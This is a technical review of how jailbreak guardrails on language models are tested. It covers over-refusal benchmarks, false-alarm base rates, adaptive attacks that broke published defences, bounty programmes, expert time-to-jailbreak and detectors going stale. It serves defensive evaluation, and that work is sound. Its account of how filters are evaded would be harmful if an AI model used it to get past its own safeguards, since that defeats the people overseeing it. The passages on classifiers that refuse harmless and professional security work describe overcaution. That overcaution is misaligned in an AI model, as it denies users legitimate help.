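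This is an extreme case on an old model, and most of the seven safeguards barely affected the attack. Luo and Han chose stronger guards and lost much less. But testing each safeguard separately would have missed over a quarter of the false refusals, so a developer has to run harmless prompts through the combined system.

The study also found two ways to misread a correlation between guards. Two of the filters missed exactly the same prompts, but only because neither blocked any of the 800 attack prompts. And when the researchers ran the same attack twice without any guard, its success across goals had a correlation of 0.62 between the two runs. Two guards can therefore appear to share a weakness just because some goals are easier to break. Running the undefended model on the same prompts helps reveal both problems.

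### Over-refusal and XSTest

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, often because it contains a word or topic that also appears in harmful ones. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call it "exaggerated safety" in *XSTest*, for which they wrote 250 harmless questions by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a dangerous-sounding word innocently, as in killing a Python process (stopping a computer program). Others ask about historical events, definitions or the private details of fictional characters.

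The test set also includes 200 harmful questions, written by changing harmless ones as little as possible, for instance from killing a process to killing a person. Without the harmful questions, a guard that lets everything through would get a perfect score.

XSTest overstates how often a guard would block normal traffic, because each of its harmless questions was written to resemble a harmful one. Most users ask for help with emails, code or homework, and few send questions like those in XSTest, such as a request for James Bond's social security number.

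The total also depends on how many questions of each type the set contains. In the original tests, GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the harmless questions overall but 52% of those about fictional characters' private details. GPT-4 is long out of date, but Luo and Han found a similar pattern and attribute their higher XSTest figures to extreme cases such as questions about fictional characters' credit cards.

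However, a guard's false positive rate in real use can be higher than its rate on XSTest. XSTest's questions are single English sentences, so the results are weak evidence of how the guard handles long documents, other languages or unusual formats. A service for doctors or security researchers may also receive many more dangerous-sounding questions than a general chatbot.

On Gemini, Luo and Han's two measures of the effect on ordinary users rank the smallest and strongest combinations in opposite order. The smallest blocked only 1.2% of XSTest but reduced the AlpacaEval win rate by 10.1%, while the strongest blocked 8.0% but reduced the win rate by only 0.5%. The win rate can fall for reasons other than blocking, and they don't report how many AlpacaEval prompts each combination blocked. A developer also needs the block rate on ordinary prompts, preferably sampled from the service's own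 traffic.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Because attacks are rare, even a guard with a low false positive rate can block far more harmless prompts than attacks. Suppose a service receives one million prompts, of which 100 are attacks, and its guard detects 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless prompts. The guard would block 90 attacks and 9,999 harmless prompts.

| | Number | Blocked |
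|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless prompts | 999,900 | about 10,000 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 blocked prompts is an attack. In general:

share of alarms that are real = bh ÷ (bh + (1 − b)f)

Here b is the share of prompts that are attacks, h is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. The guard in this example would need a false positive rate of about 0.009% for half of its alarms to be actual attacks.

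The same guard looks much better on a test set that is half attacks, where 99% of its alarms would be real. A test report should therefore give the detection rate and false positive rate separately, so that a developer can apply them to an estimate of the real mix of attacks and ordinary prompts.

Blocking a prompt whenever any guard flags it makes the problem worse. If the developer adds two more guards, each with a 1% false positive rate, the three together will block between 10,000 and 30,000 harmless prompts, depending on how much their false positives overlap. The two new guards can stop at most ten more attacks, because the first guard already stops 90 of the 100.

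The developer could instead send every flagged prompt to a second guard and block it only if the second guard also flags it. If the second guard has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, the system blocks 81 attacks and about 100 harmless prompts. Compared with using one guard, this removes 99% of the false alarms but misses nine more attacks. This setup might suit everyday misuse better than weapons requests, where one missed attack could do great harm.

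### Security, speed and false positives

In their survey and benchmark, Wang and colleagues tested guards one at a time for security, efficiency and utility. They ran nine attacks on two models and measured added delay, memory use and false positives. Their overall score for each guard is the average of five measures, each rescaled from 0 for the worst guard tested to 1 for the best. The overall scores in the table are averages of the published values.

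| Guard | ASR, Llama 3 8B | ASR, Vicuna-13B | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 64.9% | – |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 34.3% | 0.83 |
| Llama Guard on answers | 22.5% | 50.3% | 0.79 |
| SelfDefend, intent version | 15.0% | 19.9% | 0.79 |
| WildGuard on answers | 15.8% | 22.5% | 0.78 |
| WildGuard on prompts | 14.3% | 18.5% | 0.69 |
| GuardReasoner on prompts | 13.5% | 15.6% | 0.51 |

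Llama Guard ties for second place although it barely reduced the ASR on Llama 3 8B. It scores well because it is fast and rarely blocks harmless prompts, and speed, memory and false positives make up three-fifths of the overall score. GuardReasoner stopped the most attacks but ranks near the bottom because it is slow and uses a lot of memory. The ranking is useful only to a developer whose priorities match these weights, and Wang and colleagues say that the best choice depends on the deployment. They also used earlier versions of Prompt Guard and Llama Guard than Luo and Han did, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

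X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, dominates the averages for Llama 3 8B. It succeeded on 91% of goals without a guard and 92% with GuardReasoner. Across the other attacks, GuardReasoner cut the average ASR from 15.2% to 3.7%, a much better result than the table's averages, which include X-Teaming.

Most guards added no more than half a second. With the same guard, checking answers took longer than checking prompts but reduced false positives. WildGuard wrongly flagged over 10% of OR-Bench prompts when given only the prompt, and under 5% when also given the answer. An innocent reply may make it easier to recognise that a dangerous-sounding question is harmless.

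The version of SelfDefend that judges the prompt directly had the highest false positive rate on OR-Bench, at 22.1%. The intent version had a lower rate, though still one of the higher ones, so stating the intent may reduce false positives.

No guard did best on every measure. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same for guards on simulated household robots.

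### Choosing a threshold

Many guards give each prompt a score and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts. Comparing two guards at one threshold each can be misleading, because the one that catches more attacks may simply have a stricter setting.

A developer can start with a sample of real traffic, remove any attacks, and find the threshold that blocks an acceptable share of the rest. The developer should then check that share on a separate sample, because a threshold chosen to fit one sample often does worse on another. The share blocked also depends on the kind of text. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one activation-based classifier to block 1% of general instructions. With that classifier, the system refused 26% of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful goals, compared with 8% for the target model alone.

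The sample also has to be large. By the rule of three, a guard that blocks none of XSTest's 250 harmless questions could still have an underlying false positive rate of 1.2% on such questions. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false positives.

The tester then measures detection at the chosen threshold, separately for each family of attacks. The same activation-based classifier caught 89% of plain harmful requests, 22% of requests with a machine-optimised suffix and none of the fluent prompts optimised to get past it. When a plain harmful request was randomly paired with a harmless one, the classifier gave the harmful one the higher score about 93% of the time, so measuring the trade-off only on plain requests would have hidden its failure against disguised ones.

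Repeating the measurement at several thresholds gives a curve of detection rate against the share of ordinary prompts blocked. A useful report gives the detection rate for each attack family when the guard blocks, say, 0.1%, 1% and 5% of ordinary prompts, along with the number of prompts tested. When guards are combined, the tester should measure these rates on the whole system, because changing one guard's threshold may matter little if another guard already blocks the same prompts.

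The curve shows how much the false positive rate rises as detection improves. In the example with one million prompts, suppose that a stricter threshold raises detection from 90% to 95% and the false positive rate from 1% to 2%. The guard then stops five more attacks but blocks about 10,000 more harmless prompts, or 2,000 for each extra attack stopped. That may be worthwhile for requests about biological weapons but not for requests for insults, so a developer may want different thresholds for different subjects.

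IA in its original form has no threshold, so each version of its instructions gives only one pair of rates, one for false refusals and one for attacks stopped. A tester can still compare it fairly with a guard by setting the guard's threshold so that both cause the same number of false refusals, then checking which stops more attacks.

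## Testing against attackers who adapt to the layer

Most published tests of a moderation layer use attacks designed without that layer in mind. A real attacker can study what the layer blocks and change the prompt accordingly, which makes the attack adaptive. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had claimed attack success rates (ASRs) near zero, but attacks tailored to each defence's design had an ASR above 90% against most of them.

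### Why a fixed set of old attacks proves little

Defenders often train or tune a defence on known attacks and trust it to generalise. Nasr and colleagues point out that public collections of attacks are small, so a defence can easily overfit to them. A system that handles only familiar cases well is still useful in most of machine learning, but an attacker can deliberately choose unfamiliar cases to get past a defence.

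Researchers had already learned this with image classifiers. For years, people published defences against images altered slightly to fool a classifier, and others broke those defences with variants of simple, known attacks. Several of those who broke them later co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, which argues that language model researchers have since forgotten the lesson. Papers now reuse a fixed list of jailbreaks, or run a general tool such as GCG or TAP on a small budget without adapting it to the defence.

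Tests with fixed attacks and tests with adaptive attacks can give very different results. In Luo and Han's tests, Prompt Guard 2 completely stopped a fixed version of the Adaptive attack on Vicuna. Nasr and colleagues ran a search that took account of Meta's PromptGuard, and the search succeeded more than 90% of the time. The tests used different tasks and possibly different versions of the guard, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of adapting the attack, but nobody could have predicted the second result from the first.

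### The 12 defences

Ten of the 12 defences deal with prompt injection, which is a different problem from jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a harmful answer from the model, whereas in a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in something the model reads for them, such as an email or a web page.

| Defence | How it works | Problem | ASR under adaptive attack |
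|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds text to the prompt | Jailbreaks | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Adds text to the prompt | Prompt injection | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Adds text to the prompt | Prompt injection | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model | Prompt injection | 96% |
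| Protect AI | Filter | Prompt injection | Over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | Over 90% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Prompt injection | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Prompt injection | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Hidden check | Prompt injection | 76–95% |

Readers can't use the table to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the figures because they used different benchmarks for different defences and chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work on each.

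All four filters in the study were for prompt injection, so it doesn't directly test a filter against adaptive jailbreaks. A jailbreak filter might resist adaptive attacks better. An injected instruction can be quite ordinary and do harm only because the user never asked for it, which gives a filter little to detect. A jailbreak usually requests something harmful in itself, and an output guard can check the answer too.

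Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment somewhat supports this, because their guard model stopped nearly every attempt by a search aimed at it. That model may be much better than the small classifiers that Nasr and colleagues broke, or a stronger search might have broken it too.

Intent analysis (IA) wasn't among the 12 defences either. The most similar defence in the table is RPO, which also adds text to the conversation. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the prompt-based defences and those that worked without them. The closest to an adaptive test of IA is the attack that Zhuang and colleagues designed to disguise intent, which usually succeeded even with IA on.

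The study also included an online competition with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, even with limited information about the defence. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively succeeded every time. A defender who runs only the search will therefore miss weaknesses that people can find. Because this compares hundreds of people with one program, it doesn't show that a typical participant did better than the search.

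### How to run an adaptive test

The tester should first write down what the attacker knows and sees. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the model's internals, attackers who see its output with probability scores, and attackers who see only the output. What the attacker knows about the defence also matters. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time with no information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with full access to the paper and the implementation. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design, because they think a good defence shouldn't depend on secrecy.

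Official testers sometimes get more access than any real attacker would have. OpenAI says in an update on its work with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, that it gave the institute's team unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also switched off certain safeguards so that the team could test the others separately and tell which stage stopped an attack. With this much access, the time the team needs to get past the safeguards is a poor estimate of how long an outsider would take.

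The search has to run with the layer switched on and receive both the layer's verdict and the target model's answer. Without the verdict, the search can't distinguish a block by the guard from a refusal by the target, so it may use up its attempts trying to get past the wrong one. IA returns no verdict, so the search can use only the final answer unless the assumed attacker can also read the stated intention.

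A search may find a prompt that works for only one harmful goal. To find out whether the prompt is a template, the tester should insert goals that were not used in the search. A layer that fails only against prompts tailored to a single goal is much more useful than one that fails against a reusable template.

The tester also needs to fix the attack budget in advance and report it in prompts, computing time and hours of human work. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed plenty of computing power, so their figures show that an attacker can break these defences but not how quickly. If the tester records when each success occurred, readers can work out the ASR at any smaller budget.

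Skilled people should attack the layer too, and Nasr and colleagues recommend telling them how it works. The researchers suggest that academics who can't afford to run a competition spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, since they are often best placed to see its weak points. They also ask inventors to publish their code and make the defence easy for others to query.

Someone then has to read the apparent successes, because a search that is rewarded whenever the judge reports a jailbreak can end up exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of the layer's. Nasr and colleagues checked every success by hand for this reason. People also do this when money is at stake. Sharma and colleagues found that participants in their bounty programme mostly exploited the grading system rather than getting around the classifiers, and that many high-scoring answers were much less helpful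 than an unprotected model's.

Testers also need to check a sample of the apparent failures. In a public challenge run by Anthropic, the automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% for one question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions. That error is small, but one wrongly rejected answer could matter when only a handful of people out of hundreds succeed.

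If no attack gets through, the layer may still be vulnerable. The result is stronger evidence of security when the attackers are skilled and try hard.

### A weaker adaptive test

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) includes an adaptive test of its own defence, but the test falls well short of this procedure. The guard compares each prompt with about 2,400 stored jailbreak prompts, then with summaries of attack strategies from 30 research papers. If the prompt passes, the guard compares the target model's answer with stored examples of jailbroken answers. The guard detected 93.9% of existing attacks on ChatGLM3-6B, an old and weakly protected model, and wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts.

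To imitate an attacker who adapts, Chang and colleagues had a language model reword 1,440 jailbreak prompts until they no longer closely resembled the stored ones, using up to 20 rounds per prompt.

| Result on ChatGLM3-6B | Original prompts | After rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the whole input check | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| Jailbroke the target model | 4.9% | 1.4% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that making a prompt look less like known jailbreaks doesn't necessarily make it a better jailbreak. That is fair, but we can infer little about robustness from it. An attacker who did worse after rewording could go back to the original prompts, so a competent adaptive attack shouldn't score below its starting point. The drop from 4.9% to 1.4% suggests that the search was optimizing for the wrong goal.

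The search used only the similarity score from one of the guard's tools and stopped once the score was low enough. It got no feedback on whether the guard as a whole would block the prompt or whether the target model would give a harmful answer. The paper assumes a "powerful and unconstrained adversary", but it doesn't test a search guided by the guard's final verdict or attempts by a skilled person to break the guard. It also doesn't test whether someone could corrupt the stored examples, which the guard updates automatically.

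Other figures in the paper suggest that a better-informed attacker would do well against the guard. On ChatGLM3-6B, the guard detected only 75.6% of PAIR's prompts and 78.1% of TAP's, although those prompts came from an existing benchmark and weren't optimised against it. When Chang and colleagues added standard kinds of distracting text to the jailbreak prompts, the input check's detection rate fell from 93.1% to 85.9% in the worst case, which doubled the share it missed. They attribute the drop to the added text obscuring the original attack. They don't report how many of the missed prompts still worked on the target.

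### What unlimited budgets leave out

A defender can fairly object that real attackers have limited budgets. A layer that takes experts a week to break still protects against many people who would have succeeded in ten minutes without it. Nasr and colleagues state that they didn't study how hard each defence is to break, and they accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

The provider of a deployed system can respond to attacks in ways that tests on a laboratory copy leave out. A search may send thousands of prompts, and the provider can notice the pattern and ban the account. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged throughout its public challenge, but says that in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger them and update the classifiers when it found a weakness. The challenge also told participants whether each answer was good enough, whereas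 someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out.

Adapting a prompt to get past a guard can make the answer worse. Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of prompts from their bounty programme on a model with no safety training. Only about 16% succeeded, probably because the participants had altered the questions so much to get past the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of a kind that had beaten the older classifiers. On hard science questions, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other cut it to 49%. This protection may not last, since Zhu and colleagues later reported an attack on deployed classifiers that barely reduced the model's ability.

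A partly successful attack may be of little use for a long task. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on their most successful participant, who got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker needs detailed answers for ten independent steps and has a 60% chance at each, the chance of getting all ten is:

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

Their own model also allows for partial answers, and they stress that it is only an illustration. The steps of a real project aren't independent, and an attacker can retry the difficult ones or look up the answers elsewhere. Still, the calculation explains why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks.

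The objection has limits. Account bans don't help when the attacker can run the model and its guard privately, or when someone else has already found a jailbreak and published it. The objection also doesn't justify relying on tests of old templates, because a low ASR on those doesn't show how many hours a determined attacker would need. To measure that, testers have to let people adapt their attacks and record how long they take.

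### Bounties and a public challenge

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence of this kind. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants to the bounty programme and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people took an active part. They knew the system's architecture, and for most of the programme they could revise a submission once after learning which answers had passed. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points for detail as an unprotected model's answer.

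The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five.

The classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made them impractical to deploy. A more practical version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the computation required. This version refused over 95% of attacks, but in automated tests that used prepared prompts rather than people trying to break it.

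In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers meant to block chemical weapons content. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 combined hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, and another used a borderline case. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

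If the company had stopped the challenge after five days, it could have announced that nobody had passed. A report of the result should therefore include the hours spent and the number of people who took part, as well as the final count.

Cunningham and colleagues later compared four systems using similar bounty programmes. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The table also includes their figures for ordinary users and compute use.

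| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Prompts sent by testers | Jailbreaks per million prompts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier that reads prompt and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

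The clearest improvement is the reduction in compute. The production version runs a lightweight check on the target model's own activations for all traffic and sends only about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. A refusal rate of 0.05% means about 500 blocked prompts per million.

Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.05%, when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system. The paper's headline comparison shows a larger drop because it uses the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported.

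The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. At the older system's rate, 198,000 prompts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation treats the prompts as independent and the older rate as exact, so the real uncertainty is greater. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and payments partway through the series.

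The older design also looks weaker here than in the original bounty programme. Attackers found four universal jailbreaks when its refusal rate was low enough for real use, but none for the version that refused 44% of traffic. The two programmes differed in other ways, but some of the original robustness probably came from refusing so much. Outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version although the bounty programme had produced none, so bounty participants aren't the strongest attackers.

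### How long experts take

UK AISI reports how long its experts need to break a system, which is more useful to a defender than ASR. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests on the older system, because a publicly known weakness still worked. For the newer system, they had to develop a new attack, which took over 7 hours. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

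The forty-fold increase supports people who say that layers make attacks significantly harder. But in the same report, the institute says it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, with accuracy close to that of an unprotected model. The two sides of the argument contradict each other little, because a layer can make attacks harder and still be bypassed.

The protection is also very uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a UK AISI speaker said the same model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. A developer therefore can't use the time for one subject to rate the whole product. More capable models weren't reliably safer. UK AISI found that a model's score on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, and it attributes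 the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into safeguards.

### The models of 2026

Results for the latest models are mixed. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said before launching Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that the US government, UK AISI and other outside organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking them without finding a universal jailbreak. If so, UK AISI's unbroken record of success had ended, at least within the time and scope of those tests.

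OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did worse in a similar period. According to its system card (OpenAI's published safety report), as reported by the security website Penligent, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks and appeared to leave the model's ability intact. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The two companies' models can't be ranked from these tests, which may have differed in access, subject and effort.

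OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks from earlier testing, new rounds of automated attacks, and internal and external testing. It also trained Astra to refuse more readily when the system has flagged a user as potentially high risk. OpenAI's safety overview says Astra also refuses harmless requests less often. These are comparisons with Sol, so a defender can't learn from them how many hours an expert would need to break Astra.

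Anthropic says in its system card for Fable 5.1 that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak", which does not rule out less severe ones. The model's classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's, and Anthropic accepts that they will block some harmless work.

When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, the system passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead of refusing, according to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An attacker may therefore get an answer even though the classifier has worked. Testers need to record which model wrote each answer, or they could count a reply from Opus 4.8 as a successful attack on Fable 5.

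This caution also hinders professional security testers. In its framework for Fable's safeguards, Anthropic says it expects to block penetration testing, red teaming and bug-bounty work on Fable 5, because these activities look much like real attacks. It plans to keep doing so until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows to be legitimate.

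## Retesting as models, templates and filters change

A durability result describes one target model, one moderation layer and one set of templates on the day of the test. It goes out of date when a provider replaces the model or retrains the filter, when developers add published templates to their safety training, or when attackers reword a template that the layer has learned to block. Some of these changes make a system safer and others make it less safe, so a tester can't assume that old templates get weaker every year.

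### How long shared templates last

The most detailed record of templates in circulation is *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which covers 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. The paper groups the prompts into 131 clusters of similar wording. About 91% of the clusters had fewer than nine prompts. People shared these for an average of 42 days, compared with 208 days for the larger clusters.

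These figures measure how long people kept posting versions of a template, not how long it worked. The study also lasted only about a year, so it can't show whether some templates survive for several years.

Some of the templates that testers collect as new from public sites may already be months old. One cluster appeared on Discord 109 days before it reached websites and 142 days before it reached Reddit. Its users had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

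Shen and colleagues also ran the same prompts on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for plain requests, prompts from the larger clusters, and a sample of the remaining prompts.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Plain requests | Larger clusters, average | Larger clusters, best prompt | Other prompts, average | Other prompts, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
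| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The templates worked about as well in June as in March, then mostly failed on the November version. A tester who had extrapolated from the March and June results would have greatly overestimated how well the templates worked in November.

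The rate in the plain-request column is high partly because the questions included legal and financial advice and political lobbying, which the model often answered. That rate barely changed, so the November version hadn't become more cautious about these questions in general, but it had become much better at refusing the templates. The average template now succeeded less often than the plain request. Luo and Han found the same for personas on later models, with success rates of 0% to 1%.

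The November version also refused harmless questions, such as simple arithmetic, when they came inside a blocked template, so the system was reacting to the template. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. Reworded versions of the most effective prompt succeeded up to 85.7% of the time, compared with 47.7% for the original.

### A newer model can be weaker

Although updates favoured the defender in the GPT-3.5 results, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* found that Fable 5.1 did worse overall than Fable 5. The success rate of tree search (TAP) on child-safety goals fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, but that of one-shot persuasion (PAP) on criminal and economic goals rose from 0.5% to 15.7%. Retesting only one of these combinations of attack and goal would have misrepresented the new version.

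Part of the overall change came from how often the models replied. Fable 5 gave a non-empty answer to 56.1% of the prompts in the comparison, and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. An empty answer can't be harmful, so a retest should record the reply rate alongside the ASR.

Franco acknowledges that rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker model would show how much of the increase came from the change of attacker, but he hasn't done it. A tester who changes the attacker model should rerun the old target with the new attacker while that target is still available.

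Judging was better controlled because one panel of five models judged the apparent successes for all three targets. It replaced an earlier panel that had one very lenient member. Testers can make the same correction only if they have kept the full answers from earlier rounds.

### Training a guard on the first few attacks

A defender can also retrain the guard to try to keep up with new templates. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a guard can learn from very few examples. It used six kinds of attack, including PAIR, ReNeLLM and ciphers, on three target models that are now old: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

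For each kind of attack, the defender sees between one and 25 successful prompts. A language model summarises the strategy in an example and writes similar prompts for other harmful goals, making up to 1,000 attempts per kind. The defender then trains an input guard, Llama Guard 2, on the examples, the generated variants and a similar number of harmless prompts.

Retrained using one example of each attack, the guard cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new prompts of the same kinds and by 93.6% on variants it hadn't seen.

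Much of this came from the generated variants. When Peng and colleagues trained the guard on repeated copies of the observed example, the attack success rate averaged about 12% over both test sets. When they used the full set of variants, it was about 1.3%. Another defence, which wrote text-matching rules from the same examples, also did well on familiar attacks, but its performance dropped much more than the guard's on the unseen variants.

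These results are encouraging for copied templates, but the researchers chose the changes in the "unseen" variants in advance. No attacker studied the retrained guard to find a way past it. Peng and colleagues say that attackers who know how the response works may be able to exploit it.

Later systems use the same idea. Anthropic designed its deployed classifiers so that it could update them with new training data, and Chang and colleagues built a guard that stores the attacks it misses. Starting with no stored examples, that guard raised its detection rate from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts on average, in tests with older, weakly protected models as the targets. This improvement came from a feedback loop that learns only from prompts that the input check misses and the output check catches. The system can still learn about attacks that get past both checks from outside sources,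 because it also collects new jailbreak prompts and summarises research papers from the web.

### What happens to a filter over ten months

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how fast a filter goes out of date. They put 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones in date order, from February to December 2023. They trained a small language model on the first month's prompts to detect jailbreaks, then tested it on the months that followed.

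One version of the detector never changed. Another retrained every week on the dataset's checked labels, which would require constant human work in practice. A third avoided that work by labelling each week's prompts itself and retraining on those labels as if they were correct. The table shows the share of jailbreak prompts each version missed (the false negative rate) at two fixed false positive rates.

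| Training | Missed at 1% false positives | Missed at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Weekly retraining, checked labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Weekly retraining, its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

At the stricter setting, the share of jailbreaks the unchanged detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% by the last month. Retraining prevented nearly all of that increase, even without new human labels. Piet and colleagues attribute this to the slow pace of change, since most new templates looked enough like old ones for the detector to label them correctly.

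The data may make the task look easier than it is. About three-quarters of the jailbreak prompts are simulated. Piet and colleagues took 76 templates from one website, used votes to estimate how popular each was on a given day, and filled them with different harmful goals. The detector therefore saw many templates repeatedly. The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector and don't change their prompts to get past it.

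Self-labelling stopped working well when the detector began with too little data. With one week of labelled prompts instead of a month, the detector couldn't reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks when it retrained weekly and 4.5% when every two months, which was no better than never retraining. With checked labels, it missed at most 0.4% on either schedule.

### Why retraining can't cover everything

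A retrained guard learns to block prompts that resemble its examples. It will often catch a reworded prompt that keeps the same structure, but it may miss a different kind of attack. Piet and colleagues tested their continuously retrained detector on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attacks missing from its training data. It caught 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that drew harmful answers and 14% of the GCG ones. If a detector is retrained on its own labels, a new attack it missed enters the training data as harmless, which can reinforce the mistake.

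Someone or something else has to detect the first successful attacks. Peng and colleagues assume that the provider can identify harmful answers after sending them. They suggest using bug bounties and monitoring to find new attacks, and warn that rapid response may be inadequate when one answer could do serious harm.

Piet and colleagues propose a monitor that checks whether a suspicious prompt uses a reusable template. When the target model gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the template from the request, then tries the template with ten other harmful requests. If the answers cover at least five types of harm, it reports a jailbreak. The monitor caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG prompts. On the main dataset, it missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, so it is better suited to finding new examples than to replacing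 the detector.

Retraining can also raise false positives. Many jailbreaks look like ordinary role-play, so a guard that learns to block their templates may also block people who use similar prompts for a game or story. Every method that Peng and colleagues tested increased refusals of harmless prompts, though the increase was small for the best one. They drew the harmless prompts for training and testing from the same collection of chats, so the increase could be larger on other traffic. A tester should therefore rerun the harmless prompts whenever the guard changes.

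### A retest routine

A tester needs two sets of attacks, a frozen set for comparing results over time and a fresh set for measuring current risk. The frozen set contains the same prompts every time, so a change in its score must come from the system, the way the tester ran the test, or chance. The fresh set contains recent templates, reworded versions of blocked ones and new runs of search attacks such as PAIR, all with harmful goals that earlier tests didn't use. The tester should write down how to assemble the fresh set so that whoever does the next round doesn't accidentally choose easier or harder attacks.

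The frozen set should stay private, because developers can train on anything published. Even a private set isn't fully protected, since a commercial provider receives every prompt the tester sends. After each round, the tester can also freeze a copy of that round's fresh set.

Each round should include the attacks with and without the layer, and plain requests with the same query budget. The judge and number of attempts should stay the same between rounds. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), attacks in languages with little training data had an average ASR of 96.0% when a program looked for keywords and 2.7% when a language model used the StrongREJECT instructions. A tester who switched from the first judge to the second between rounds could report a large improvement in an unchanged system. In the same study, changing the number and arrangement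 of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

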